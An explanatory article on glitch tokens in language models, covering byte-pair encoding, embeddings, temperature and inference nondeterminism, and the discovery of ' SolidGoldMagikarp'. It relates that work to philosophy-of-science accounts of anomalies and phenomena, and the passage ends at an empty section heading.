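# Glitch tokens and the study of language models through their anomalies

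## How a language model turns text into tokens

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model fails to handle in a simple task, such as repeating it. The best-known one is ' SolidGoldMagikarp', with a space at the front. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, and it answered "distribute". In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of glitch tokens in the newer models GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

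A language model takes in and produces tokens rather than working directly on letters or words, which helps explain the failure. Tokens are chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few bytes, each with its own number. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model gets it and turns the model's output numbers back into text. The fixed list of all tokens is called the vocabulary. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is a single entry on that list for several models, and most of what follows depends on how it got there and how training then affected it.

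### Building a vocabulary by merging

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. These systems typically had vocabularies limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words, so they handled names and long German compounds poorly. The adapted method starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often. The *Transformers documentation* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and the software to run them, still lists BPE as the most popular tokenization algorithm in the company's library. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 are among the models that use it.

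*Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a page of Hugging Face's online course, demonstrates the procedure on a toy corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u+g occurs in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", for a total of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 occurrences. No other pair is as frequent, so "ug" becomes the first new token. The program then recounts the pairs and repeats the merging step.

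| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | Corpus after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |

Recounting the pairs after each merge can change which pair is merged next. Before any merge, p+u was the second most frequent pair, with 17 occurrences against 16 for u+n. Once "ug" is a unit, "pug" no longer contains a p followed by a bare u, so p+u drops to 12 and u+n becomes the next pair to merge.

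After four merges the vocabulary has eleven entries: b, g, h, n, p, s, u, ug, un, hug, pun. Its size is always the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, and the number of merges is the only setting the developer has to choose.

To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, so the same text always produces the same tokens. The word "bug" becomes b·ug. The word "unhug", which the corpus does not contain, goes from u·n·h·u·g to u·n·h·ug, then un·h·ug, then un·hug.

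The procedure merges pairs based only on how often they occur. If the string "sgbn" had been pasted into the toy corpus 1,000 times, the program would merge s+g, then sg+b, then sgb+n, all before it formed "ug", and "sgbn" would be a token just like "hug". The result would be the same whether the 1,000 copies came from 1,000 documents or from one log file, which is why ' SolidGoldMagikarp', a Reddit username, became a token.

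Merges also leave unused tokens in the vocabulary. Once "sgbn" exists, "sg" and "sgb" no longer occur on their own in the corpus, but both keep their entries. Sennrich and colleagues noticed this in 2015, when their vocabulary contained "safeguar" even though every occurrence had been merged into "safeguard". They saw no such symbols in their test text and mentioned the issue in a footnote.

### Bytes and spaces

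The toy vocabulary cannot represent "mug" because it has no m. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, avoids this problem by starting from bytes instead of letters. Every digital text is a sequence of bytes, and there are only 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes them all can represent any input. Starting from the full set of Unicode characters would have required over 130,000 entries before the first merge. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, consisting of the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special marker for the end of a document.

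Plain BPE on bytes wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" as well as "dog". Radford and colleagues therefore barred merges between different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation, but made an exception for the space, because letting spaces merge with words compressed the text much better. As a result, a word's token usually includes the space in front of it. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) lists " the" with its space as token 262 and " at" as token 379. In a four-sentence demonstration corpus on Hugging Face's course page, the first merge joins a space to the letter t.

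So a word at the start of a text and the same word in mid-sentence are generally two entries with two unrelated numbers. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is an entry only with its leading space. Without the space, the tokenizer has to build the name from shorter tokens, and the model receives a different input. (Some software prints the space as "Ġ" or as an underscore, which is why the same token appears in several spellings in the literature.)

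One space can change a model's answer. In the model that Tang and colleagues tested, "fortawesome" is a glitch token, and the model described it as a game about building forts. With a space added, the tokenizer cuts "fort awesome" into ordinary tokens, and the model correctly described a library of icons.

Tokenizers split numbers just as unevenly. In examples from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 127 is one token, while 677 and 804 are each two tokens.

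### From numbers to vectors and back

A token's number is only a lookup key, so token 262 has no more in common with token 263 than with token 40,000. The key identifies a row in a large table, and that row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. These values usually start out random, and training adjusts them. The token's spelling is not part of the model's input.

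The embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt pass through the model's layers, which combine and transform them. At the last position this produces a final vector, the final state, here called h. To choose what comes next, the model compares h with a second set of vectors, one for each vocabulary entry, called unembeddings. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. For a token i with unembedding uᵢ,

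scoreᵢ = h · uᵢ

This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for the whole vocabulary.

In a simplified example with vectors of two numbers instead of thousands, suppose h is (2, 1). If the unembedding of " hug" is (1, 1), its logit is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. If the unembeddings of " pun" and " bun" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their logits are 2 and −2. In a vocabulary of just these three tokens, softmax gives " hug" a probability of 73%, " pun" 27% and " bun" about half a percent. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

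To repeat a word, the model has to turn the embedding of a token into a final state that lies close to the *unembedding* of the same token, because it cannot copy letters. This works only if training has set both vectors to suitable values.

How the program picks a token depends on a setting called temperature. The program divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / T)

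At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the share of " hug" in the example rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 59%. As T approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 100%. Dividing by zero is undefined, so at "temperature 0" the software picks that token directly, and the same prompt should give the same output every time.

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt does not quite always produce the same output. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that tiny rounding errors change which token is chosen when two logits are almost equal. A commenter on their LessWrong post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, had seen this with ordinary prompts too, and estimated that the probability of likely tokens varied by about 1% from one call to the next. Temperature 0 still removes deliberate randomness, so an odd answer at that setting cannot come from an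 unlucky draw from the probabilities.

### Tied and untied embeddings

Some models use one table for both jobs, so a token's embedding and unembedding are the same vector. These embeddings are called "tied". Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying because it improved predictions in the networks of the time and saved memory. The saving can be large in small models. The smallest Pythia model keeps two separate tables, which hold over 73% of its parameters, according to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*.

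Press and Wolf also worked out how a single training step changes each table, which helps explain how rare tokens behave. In an untied model, the step changes a token's embedding only if that token is in the input, but it changes every token's unembedding. If the model gave token k probability pₖ, k's unembedding moves towards h by an amount proportional to 1 − pₖ when k was the correct next token, and away from h by an amount proportional to pₖ when it was not. Training on text that never contains a token would therefore leave its embedding roughly where it started, while each step moved its unembedding slightly away from h.

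In a tied model, both kinds of update change the same vector, and the output-side updates dominate. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of the open model OLMo-1B. After the best linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) of 0.72 with the untied model's unembeddings and only 0.53 with its embeddings. The two versions had somewhat different training data, which may have affected the comparison, but GPT-Neo and Pythia show the same pattern. Anyone who studies the "embeddings" of a tied model is therefore mostly studying vectors that training shaped for output.

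GPT-2's input and output embeddings are tied, while those of GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, are untied. There is little public evidence about GPT-3, but one commenter on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* believed that OpenAI had trained it untied. Among more recent models, smaller ones tend to be tied and larger ones untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B as untied. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are untied.

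### The vocabulary comes before the training

Developers must fix the vocabulary before they train the model, because the tables need one row per entry and the training text has to go through the tokenizer first. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the vocabulary is built in a separate step, from its own, usually smaller, sample of text. Ideally that sample resembles the model's training text, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it does.

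Developers often reuse a model's vocabulary in later models. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to by the end of 2017. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes how OpenAI later extended this collection with links from January to October 2018 and ran the result through the existing GPT-2 tokenizer. GPT-3 kept the same 50,257 tokens (Rumbelow and Watkins, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, 2023), although the extended WebText supplied only 22% of its training mix and a filtered crawl of the wider web supplied 60%. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which other developers trained on different text, also use GPT-2's vocabulary.

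By contrast, the developers of GPT-NeoX built a new vocabulary of about the same size from the Pile, the collection of text on which they also trained the model. Land and Bartolo found very few badly trained tokens in it, and thought this was partly because the vocabulary and the model were based on the same text.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. It continues whatever text it gets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. To make it do a task, Brown, Mann and colleagues put a description of the task into the prompt, often with about 10 to 100 worked examples, and let the model continue the pattern.

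Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. When the examples are requests paired with suitable responses, this produces an instruction-tuned model, such as the ones used in ChatGPT and other chatbots. Fine-tuning ordinarily leaves the tokenizer and existing vocabulary unchanged, so the tuned model can still receive any token that the base model handles badly.

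A failed repetition is stronger evidence of a problem in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. Given the line 'Please repeat the string "hug"', a base model may well continue with a second exercise of the same sort, as if the line came from a worksheet, and this would be a good continuation. An instruction-tuned model should answer "hug", so something has gone wrong when it does not. But tuning also shapes its answers, which makes it harder to tell how much of a strange reply is due to the token. Rumbelow and Watkins began with ChatGPT, which had no temperature control and changed from day to day. They moved their tests to davinci-instruct-beta, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, because they assumed it was the model best able to follow such a simple request, and ran it at temperature 0.

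## The discovery of the tokens GPT-3 could not repeat

In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were in London at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, working on a method they named prompt generation. They were not looking for faults in the vocabulary. The idea came from work on image classifiers, where researchers can start from a random picture and adjust it step by step to maximise the classifier's confidence that it shows a goldfish. The result gives some idea of which features the classifier has learned to associate with goldfish. Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to do the same for language models by finding the prompt most likely to produce a given completion. Because a token cannot change gradually into another token, their method adjusts embeddings instead and keeps pulling them back towards those of real tokens.

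The method depends on related tokens having neighbouring embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins looked for groups of nearby embeddings with k-means clustering. This procedure starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps. Many of the clusters made sense, and they came out much the same from different random starting points.

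To see what a cluster was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to its centre, expecting a typical member of the cluster. The same handful of tokens turned up near the centre of one cluster after another, usually without belonging to the cluster. Some were control characters, and others were long strings such as ' TheNitromeFan', ' SolidGoldMagikarp' and 'cloneembedreportprint'. Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings. They then guessed that many of them lay near the centroid of the whole vocabulary, which was true in two of the three models they checked.

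Commenters pointed out that the strings kept appearing in the cluster analysis because of a known effect called hubness, in which a few points in a space with hundreds of dimensions tend to be the nearest neighbours of a great many others. For that reason, one commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post did not see why the finding had attracted so much attention. However, hubness does not predict that a chatbot will misread the strings.

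Rumbelow and Watkins discovered this by chance. They searched the web for the strings, found nothing substantial and asked ChatGPT about them, and got the answer "distribute". Watkins (2024) dates this to mid-January 2023 in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, a retrospective named after another of the tokens. ChatGPT's other substitutions looked just as arbitrary. Over many attempts, it reliably repeated ' TheNitromeFan' as "182", ' guiActiveUn' as "reception" and ' Smartstocks' as "Followers". A couple of weeks later ' Smartstocks' had become "406", and later still ChatGPT stopped after the opening quotation mark. It stalled in the same way on most of the other strange tokens.

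### From a few strings to the whole vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins systematically tested davinci-instruct-beta with twelve prompts. They wrote six versions of a request to repeat the string and used each with both single and double quotation marks. Changing the type of quotation mark often changed the answer completely, even at temperature 0.

The quotation marks also affected how the string was tokenized. A reader noticed that ChatGPT could repeat 'rawdownload' when the prompt had no quotation marks around it. Replies explained that the string then follows a space, and the tokenizer splits " rawdownload" into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download". When a quotation mark comes directly before the string, the model receives the single token 30905 and fails. The letters are the same in both cases, so the word itself can't be the cause.

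After testing 73 tokens this way, Rumbelow and Watkins ran the entire vocabulary through similar prompts.

| Step | Tokens remaining |
|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 50,257 |
| Remove those that davinci-instruct-beta repeated at temperature 0 | a few thousand |
| Remove those that ChatGPT repeated when given lists of 50 | 374 |
| Sort by type of failure | about 133 "truly weird", 241 "merely confused" |

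In the first step, a program compared each answer with the token, ignoring differences in capitals and quotation marks. A token had to fail in both models to be among the 374 on the list, which make up 0.7% of the vocabulary.

The "merely confused" tokens are mostly fragments of familiar words. ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics", "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". It could write these fragments as part of other text but tended not to write them alone, which is not very surprising, since they rarely appear alone. Rumbelow and Watkins set them aside and concentrated on tokens that made ChatGPT stall or substitute something unrelated, or that drew insulting, sinister or bizarre answers from davinci-instruct-beta.

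They admitted that this division was fuzzy and that weirdness came in degrees. For example, ' Leilan' and 'aterasu' are among the 241 "merely confused" tokens, but both were also among the additions that later brought the "truly weird" list to 141. Still, the sweep seems to have found a real effect. A reader who wrote a similar script for another GPT-3 model, text-curie-001, reported two failures missing from the published list, 'herical' and 'oreAnd', and both are among the 241.

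The best evidence that the failures were specific to these tokens comes from a smaller test on the open models GPT-2 and GPT-J. These are base models, which don't respond well to a plain request to repeat something, so Rumbelow and Watkins gave them three examples of a string followed by a copy of itself, then a fourth string to copy.

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
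|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models copied nearly all of the nonsense strings, although a random run of letters and digits is at least as unfamiliar as ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. This is presumably because the tokenizer cuts such a string into short pieces that are common in training text. So the failures can't be due to the string being unfamiliar. The models also didn't fail on glitch tokens every time. GPT-2 XL copied half of them, even though it is much smaller than GPT-J, and Rumbelow and Watkins could offer only hypotheses about why.

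### What the models wrote instead

The answers from davinci-instruct-beta fell into several kinds, and ChatGPT produced some of the same ones.

| Kind of output | Token in the prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| Substitution | ' SolidGoldMagikarp' | "distribute" |
| Insult | 'StreamerBot' | "You're a jerk." |
| Misspelling | 'SpaceEngineers' | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
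| Another glitch token | 'EStreamFrame' | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |

The outputs also included jokes, religious statements, useless advice on pronunciation and refusals on security grounds. Rumbelow and Watkins chose these examples from a very large number of completions and did not say how often each kind occurred. Their catalogue therefore shows the range of outputs, but the insults may be much rarer than their fame suggests.

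Readers soon found that some of the answers were less mysterious than they looked. One asked ChatGPT "What is 龍喚士?", where the three characters are a glitch token, and ChatGPT asked for more context. When the reader told it to repeat the original question, it wrote "What is?" Apparently the token had simply dropped out, and the "evasion" was a reasonable reply to a question with a hole in it. (The same reader could not reproduce the insults or the religious outputs, but the example is from ChatGPT, while those outputs came from davinci-instruct-beta.)

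ChatGPT replaced other tokens with text that fit the context. Another commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post told it to repeat "2+5=ertodd" exactly, and it wrote "2+5=7". Given the opening of a limerick about "a Mechdragon from New Orleans", it wrote about "a person from New Orleans".

"Distribute" needs a different explanation, because nothing in the prompt suggests it. A reader of the follow-up post asked text-davinci-003, another instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, for words associated with each known glitch token. For ' SolidGoldMagikarp' the list began with "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide". These are near-synonyms of "distribute", so the substitution carried over to a different task and a different model. For ' gmaxwell', the username of a Bitcoin developer, the same prompt gave "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin", which are accurate associations. Evidently the models had learned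 much more about some glitch tokens than others.

Davinci-instruct-beta sometimes wrote one glitch token when asked to repeat another, which also counts against the early label "unspeakable tokens". It produced ' Dragonbound' when a prompt with a stray quotation mark asked it to repeat 龍喚士, but it answered "Deity" to all twelve prompts that asked for ' Dragonbound' itself. Rumbelow and Watkins recorded such links for about 80 tokens and drew them as a graph. Among the tokens they found later, 'SpaceEngineers' was an especially common answer.

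People could easily read too much into these anomalies. One reader told text-davinci-003 that the glitch tokens were a coded language and asked how the inventor of that language might describe itself. The answer began "I am a powerful being". Another reader suggested trying the prompt with random strings or ordinary tokens for comparison. The first reader went further and left the tokens out entirely, and the model still wrote about a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential, so the grand tone had come from the question.

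### The unexplained ' newcom'

The string ' newcom' remained an oddity on closer inspection. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that it appeared in about 15% of the many thousands of completions they collected from davinci-instruct-beta. When asked to repeat ' TheNitrome', for instance, the model output "You can't repeat back the string ' newcom'." The fragments 'slaught', 'senal' and 'volunte' also recurred, but far less often.

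The string ' newcom' is token 22315, and the GPT models repeat it without trouble, so it is not a glitch token. A commenter suggested that the four fragments came from text processed by a stemming program, which cuts endings off words and could turn "newcomer" into "newcom". They could also be leftovers from byte-pair encoding, like the "safeguar" that Sennrich and colleagues noticed. Either origin would explain why the vocabulary contains the fragments, but not why one of them appears in one in seven answers to requests about unrelated tokens.

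Rumbelow and Watkins speculated that ' newcom' had a "privileged position" among GPT-3's embeddings, though they said they were not sure what that would mean. GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose embeddings are public, showed no sign of the effect. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, so there was no way to test the idea.

### What was claimed, and who had seen it before

Rumbelow and Watkins published their results on 5 February 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research appears. They claimed to have found a set of tokens that cause "a previously undocumented failure mode" in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Under the heading "A possible, partial explanation", they suggested that the tokens had played little part in training, so that the model "doesn't know what to do" with them. They thought this might also explain the tokens' position near the centroid, but said they had no good argument for why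 it should.

Other people had come across parts of the phenomenon before the post. Three days earlier, Twitter users were discussing ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as a favourite token and daring each other to make GPT-3 repeat it. One had noticed that GPT-3 models reacted to it in different but fairly consistent ways. Rumbelow and Watkins had been testing the token for about two weeks by then, so it isn't clear that anyone on Twitter was first.

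Some sightings were older. An earlier LessWrong post had described a dense cluster of odd tokens in GPT-2's embeddings, and guessed that they were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but missing from the training text. The person who ran TPPStreamerBot, a Reddit bot whose name is one of the glitch tokens, had once typed an unrelated username of their own into an online text generator and got the bot's name back, which they could not explain.

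The geometry and the behaviour were already known, but separately. Rumbelow and Watkins connected them and ran a sweep that showed how far the problem extended. The earlier post on the embeddings had made a good guess at the cause, but without the strange answers it attracted far less interest.

### Different answers at temperature 0

The insult from 'StreamerBot' was the first result that made Rumbelow and Watkins doubt their experimental setup. They were running davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0, so the same prompt should have produced the same output every time. When they repeated the prompt, the model often responded that it did not know what they were talking about. The token ' guiActiveUn' produced "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often.

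Besides rounding errors, they blamed the glitch tokens themselves, which they thought might leave the model so uncertain that several continuations were nearly tied.

Watkins later observed a near-tie directly through OpenAI's interface, which showed the five highest-scoring candidates for the next token. He examined a prompt containing ' petertodd' to which the model responded by spelling out a sentence letter by letter. At one point the logit for "E" was −1.6255 and the logit for "I" was −1.6530, making "E" only about 3% more likely. The values shifted slightly between runs and sometimes swapped order, and one different letter can change the rest of the answer.

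Watkins thought that software had to use a very small positive temperature instead of exactly zero, and that the model would therefore sometimes choose a token that was nearly as probable as the top one. A commenter who had inspected the probabilities corrected him, explaining that the model always chose the top token but the logits differed between calls. This fits the small variation already seen with ordinary prompts.

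The logits can differ even when the model and the prompt are the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The usual explanation for the differing logits was that a graphics processor runs many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order.

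In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the effect of finishing order is real but does not explain most of the variation. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's alternative explanation. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with demand. The software groups its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

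*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. When the calculations no longer depended on batch size, all the outputs matched, but this required roughly 34% more computation.

If OpenAI's servers worked in a similar way in 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were right about rounding but missed the role of batch size. The second part of their guess, that glitch tokens make varying answers more common, is still open. Watkins had that impression but never had time to measure it properly. Since ordinary prompts can also produce varying answers, an unstable answer at temperature 0 is poor evidence that a prompt contains a glitch token.

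### The patch that may not have been one

On 14 February 2023, nine days after publication, Rumbelow and Watkins added a notice that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. It could now repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. The GPT-3 models on OpenAI's test site behaved as strangely as before.

Watkins now doubts that OpenAI was reacting to the publicity, though that was the natural assumption at the time. He thinks OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT around that date with one that used a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The new vocabulary has no single entry for ' SolidGoldMagikarp', so the tokenizer splits it into ordinary pieces and the problem disappears without any repair.

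This is an inference from ChatGPT's behaviour, but the token ' davidjl' supports it. It was on the list that Rumbelow and Watkins had published, so a patch aimed at their findings should have covered it. Yet Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". According to Watkins, ' davidjl' was the only token from the original group that remained in the new vocabulary. A change of vocabulary, unlike a deliberate patch, explains why this token kept failing when the others stopped.

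The older models were changing too. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta had responded with the same crude insult every time it was asked to repeat '?????-?????-'. In late December, it repeated the token correctly in 97 of 100 runs and produced the insult in the other three, so Watkins had to withdraw his earlier conclusion that GPT-3 could not produce this token. He suspected that further fine-tuning had caused the change, while a commenter thought that new hardware or software could have shifted the logits.

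By then he had begun to make screen recordings, partly because someone online had suggested that he and Rumbelow had invented their results. He had not worried about this at first, since anyone could check the outputs on OpenAI's site, but that became impossible when OpenAI withdrew all its GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. GPT-2 and GPT-J are still available, but their responses to the tokens are much duller, and neither tends to answer ' newcom'.

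## When an odd result counts as a phenomenon

The answer "You are a banana." is odd, but there may be nothing to explain. Philosophers and historians of science have studied how researchers get from a strange observation to an accepted effect. Most of their cases come from physics, but several of their distinctions also apply to language models.

### Anomalies depend on expectations

An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what observers expected from the accepted account. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that anomalies appear only against a background of such expectations. He called this background a paradigm and included theories, standard instruments and procedures in it. The more precisely researchers know what should happen, the smaller the deviation they can notice.

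Kuhn illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, who flashed playing cards at people for a fraction of a second. Some of the cards were wrong, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people named these as normal cards without hesitating. At longer exposures, some sensed a problem but described it wrongly, saying for instance that the black had a red border. Most people eventually got the cards right, and after identifying two or three of the wrong cards they had little trouble with the rest. But even at forty times the average exposure needed for a normal card, people misidentified more than 10% of the wrong ones.

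So the same output can be anomalous to one person and not to another. "Distribute" surprised Rumbelow and Watkins because they expected an instruction-tuned model to be able to repeat a word. The same failure would have been less surprising from a base model. The commenter who knew about hubness already expected something like the strings near the cluster centres.

In Kuhn's account, a discovery begins with noticing an anomaly. Researchers then explore the area around it, and the discovery is complete when they have adjusted their ideas so that they would expect the anomalous result.

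### Single readings and stable effects

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, pointed out that people don't observe that lead melts at 327 °C. Repeated measurements give slightly different thermometer readings, depending on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the experimenter notices that the lead has begun to melt. The average of the readings is an estimate of the melting point, and no single reading has to match it.

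Bogen and Woodward called the readings "data" and the melting point a "phenomenon." A theory of the structure of lead can explain why lead melts at about 327 °C, but not why one reading came out at 327.4, because too many small local causes affected that reading. Woodward (1989) described phenomena as having stable, recurrent features that "some manageably small set of factors" can produce regularly.

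A phenomenon should also be detectable in more than one way. In 1973 physicists at two laboratories found evidence for weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles. At CERN, about 100 of some 290,000 photographs of particle tracks seemed to show them. At the American laboratory NAL, which used electronic detectors, physicists counted 8 of about 330 records from the crucial run as evidence. The two sets of data looked nothing alike and depended on the details of each laboratory's equipment, but both were evidence of the same effect.

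If an effect appears only in one specialised body of data, or if its features change greatly with the details of the procedure, Bogen and Woodward would suspect an artifact, meaning a result produced by the method of observation rather than by the thing observed. Some critics object that researchers may need the theory under test to judge which data to trust, so data and phenomena are harder to separate than Bogen and Woodward suggest. Woodward's *Data and phenomena* (2011) restates the distinction and defends it against several criticisms.

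In these terms, each completion that Rumbelow and Watkins collected is a piece of data. The candidate phenomenon is that certain models fail to repeat certain tokens. A good theory of glitch tokens should explain which tokens fail, but it may never explain why one answer mentioned a banana, since that could have depended on a quotation mark or a rounding error.

In *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking (1983) argued that a chief role of experiments is to create phenomena, because few effects occur in a clean form outside the laboratory and researchers have to improve their set-up until an effect appears regularly. Bogen and Woodward considered this an exaggeration, since some phenomena, such as the melting of lead, occur without an experimenter.

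Glitch tokens seem to fit Hacking's description fairly well. Few users would have asked a chatbot to repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp', and Rumbelow and Watkins needed fixed prompts and a sweep of the vocabulary to bring out a pattern. But whatever made the models fail on these tokens was there before anyone wrote the prompts. Feest (2011), in *What exactly is stabilized when phenomena are stabilized?*, reads Hacking in a similar way, as saying that laboratories make stable phenomena accessible but don't literally bring them into existence.

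### Dufay and the two electricities

A researcher who meets an anomaly in a new field may have no theory to test. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, called research in this situation exploratory experimentation. Researchers vary many conditions, find out which ones the effect depends on, look for regularities, and form new concepts if the existing ones can't express those regularities. Burian (1997), in *Exploratory Experimentation and the Role of Histochemical Techniques*, applied the term to the biologist Jean Brachet's use of chemical techniques to study cells. Schiaffonati has since extended the idea to computing, where not everything researchers do is a traditional controlled experiment.

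One of Steinle's examples is Charles Dufay, a French chemist who took up electricity in the early 1730s. Experimenters knew that rubbed glass or amber attracts light objects, and Stephen Gray had recently shown in England that this power can travel along a thread. With no agreed theory to work from, Dufay tried one material after another and found that almost any solid except metal becomes electric if warmed and then rubbed. He could make metals electric too, by resting them on dry glass and bringing a rubbed tube near them.

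Some of the regularities Dufay found disappeared when he tested them further. In a letter that the Royal Society printed in 1734, he described hanging up nine silk ribbons of different colours and bringing a rubbed glass tube towards them. The tube attracted the black ribbon first, then the white, and the red one last. This looked like an effect of colour, which Gray had also suspected. But when Dufay warmed the ribbons, the tube no longer attracted the black and white ones more strongly, and when he wetted them, it attracted them all equally. He then used a prism to throw coloured light onto white gauze, and the colours made no difference. He concluded that the dyes had caused the differences between the ribbons.

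Another regularity held up better. A piece of gold leaf flew to the rubbed tube, touched it, then flew away and hovered above it. If the leaf touched something else, the tube attracted the leaf again. Dufay inferred that an electrified body attracts unelectrified things and repels them once they have picked up electricity from it.

Dufay then held a rubbed piece of copal, a hard tree resin, near a leaf that was hovering above the glass. The copal and the leaf were both electrified, so by his rule the copal should have repelled the leaf. Instead the leaf flew to it, which Dufay admitted had disconcerted him greatly. The attraction was an anomaly only because he had just worked out the rule that it broke. Amber and sealing wax also attracted the leaf, while rubbed glass and rock crystal repelled it.

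A single kind of electricity couldn't account for this, so Dufay proposed two. He named them vitreous, for glass and similar materials, and resinous, for amber, copal and the like. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract. This also gave him a test for unclassified materials. Silk thread was known to take the resinous kind, so any electrified body that repelled an electrified thread was resinous, and any that attracted it was vitreous.

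His classification still needed correction. In the 1750s John Canton showed that a roughened glass tube could take either kind of electricity, depending on what he rubbed it with. The two kinds therefore did not correspond to two classes of material, but physicists still distinguish them as positive and negative charge.

Feest's account of how phenomena become stable helps make sense of such corrections. She distinguishes surface regularities, which are patterns in the data, from the hidden regularities that researchers think lie behind them. In her example, chunking, people remember more digits when they group them, as in 661-8400. To show that the effect is robust, psychologists have to vary the digits, the people and the memory test. But with each variation, they have to ask whether they are still studying the same effect. If patients with memory damage did well on some chunking tasks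 and badly on others, psychologists might decide that "the chunking effect" was really two effects. Feest concludes that neither kind of regularity can become stable alone, and that researchers stabilize the fit between them.

The same difficulty affects replication. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Feest discusses, asked how anyone can tell a failure to repeat an experiment from a successful repetition with a negative result. When ChatGPT repeated 'rawdownload' without quotation marks, the tokens had changed, so this was a different experiment and not the counterexample it appeared to be.

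### X-rays and N-rays

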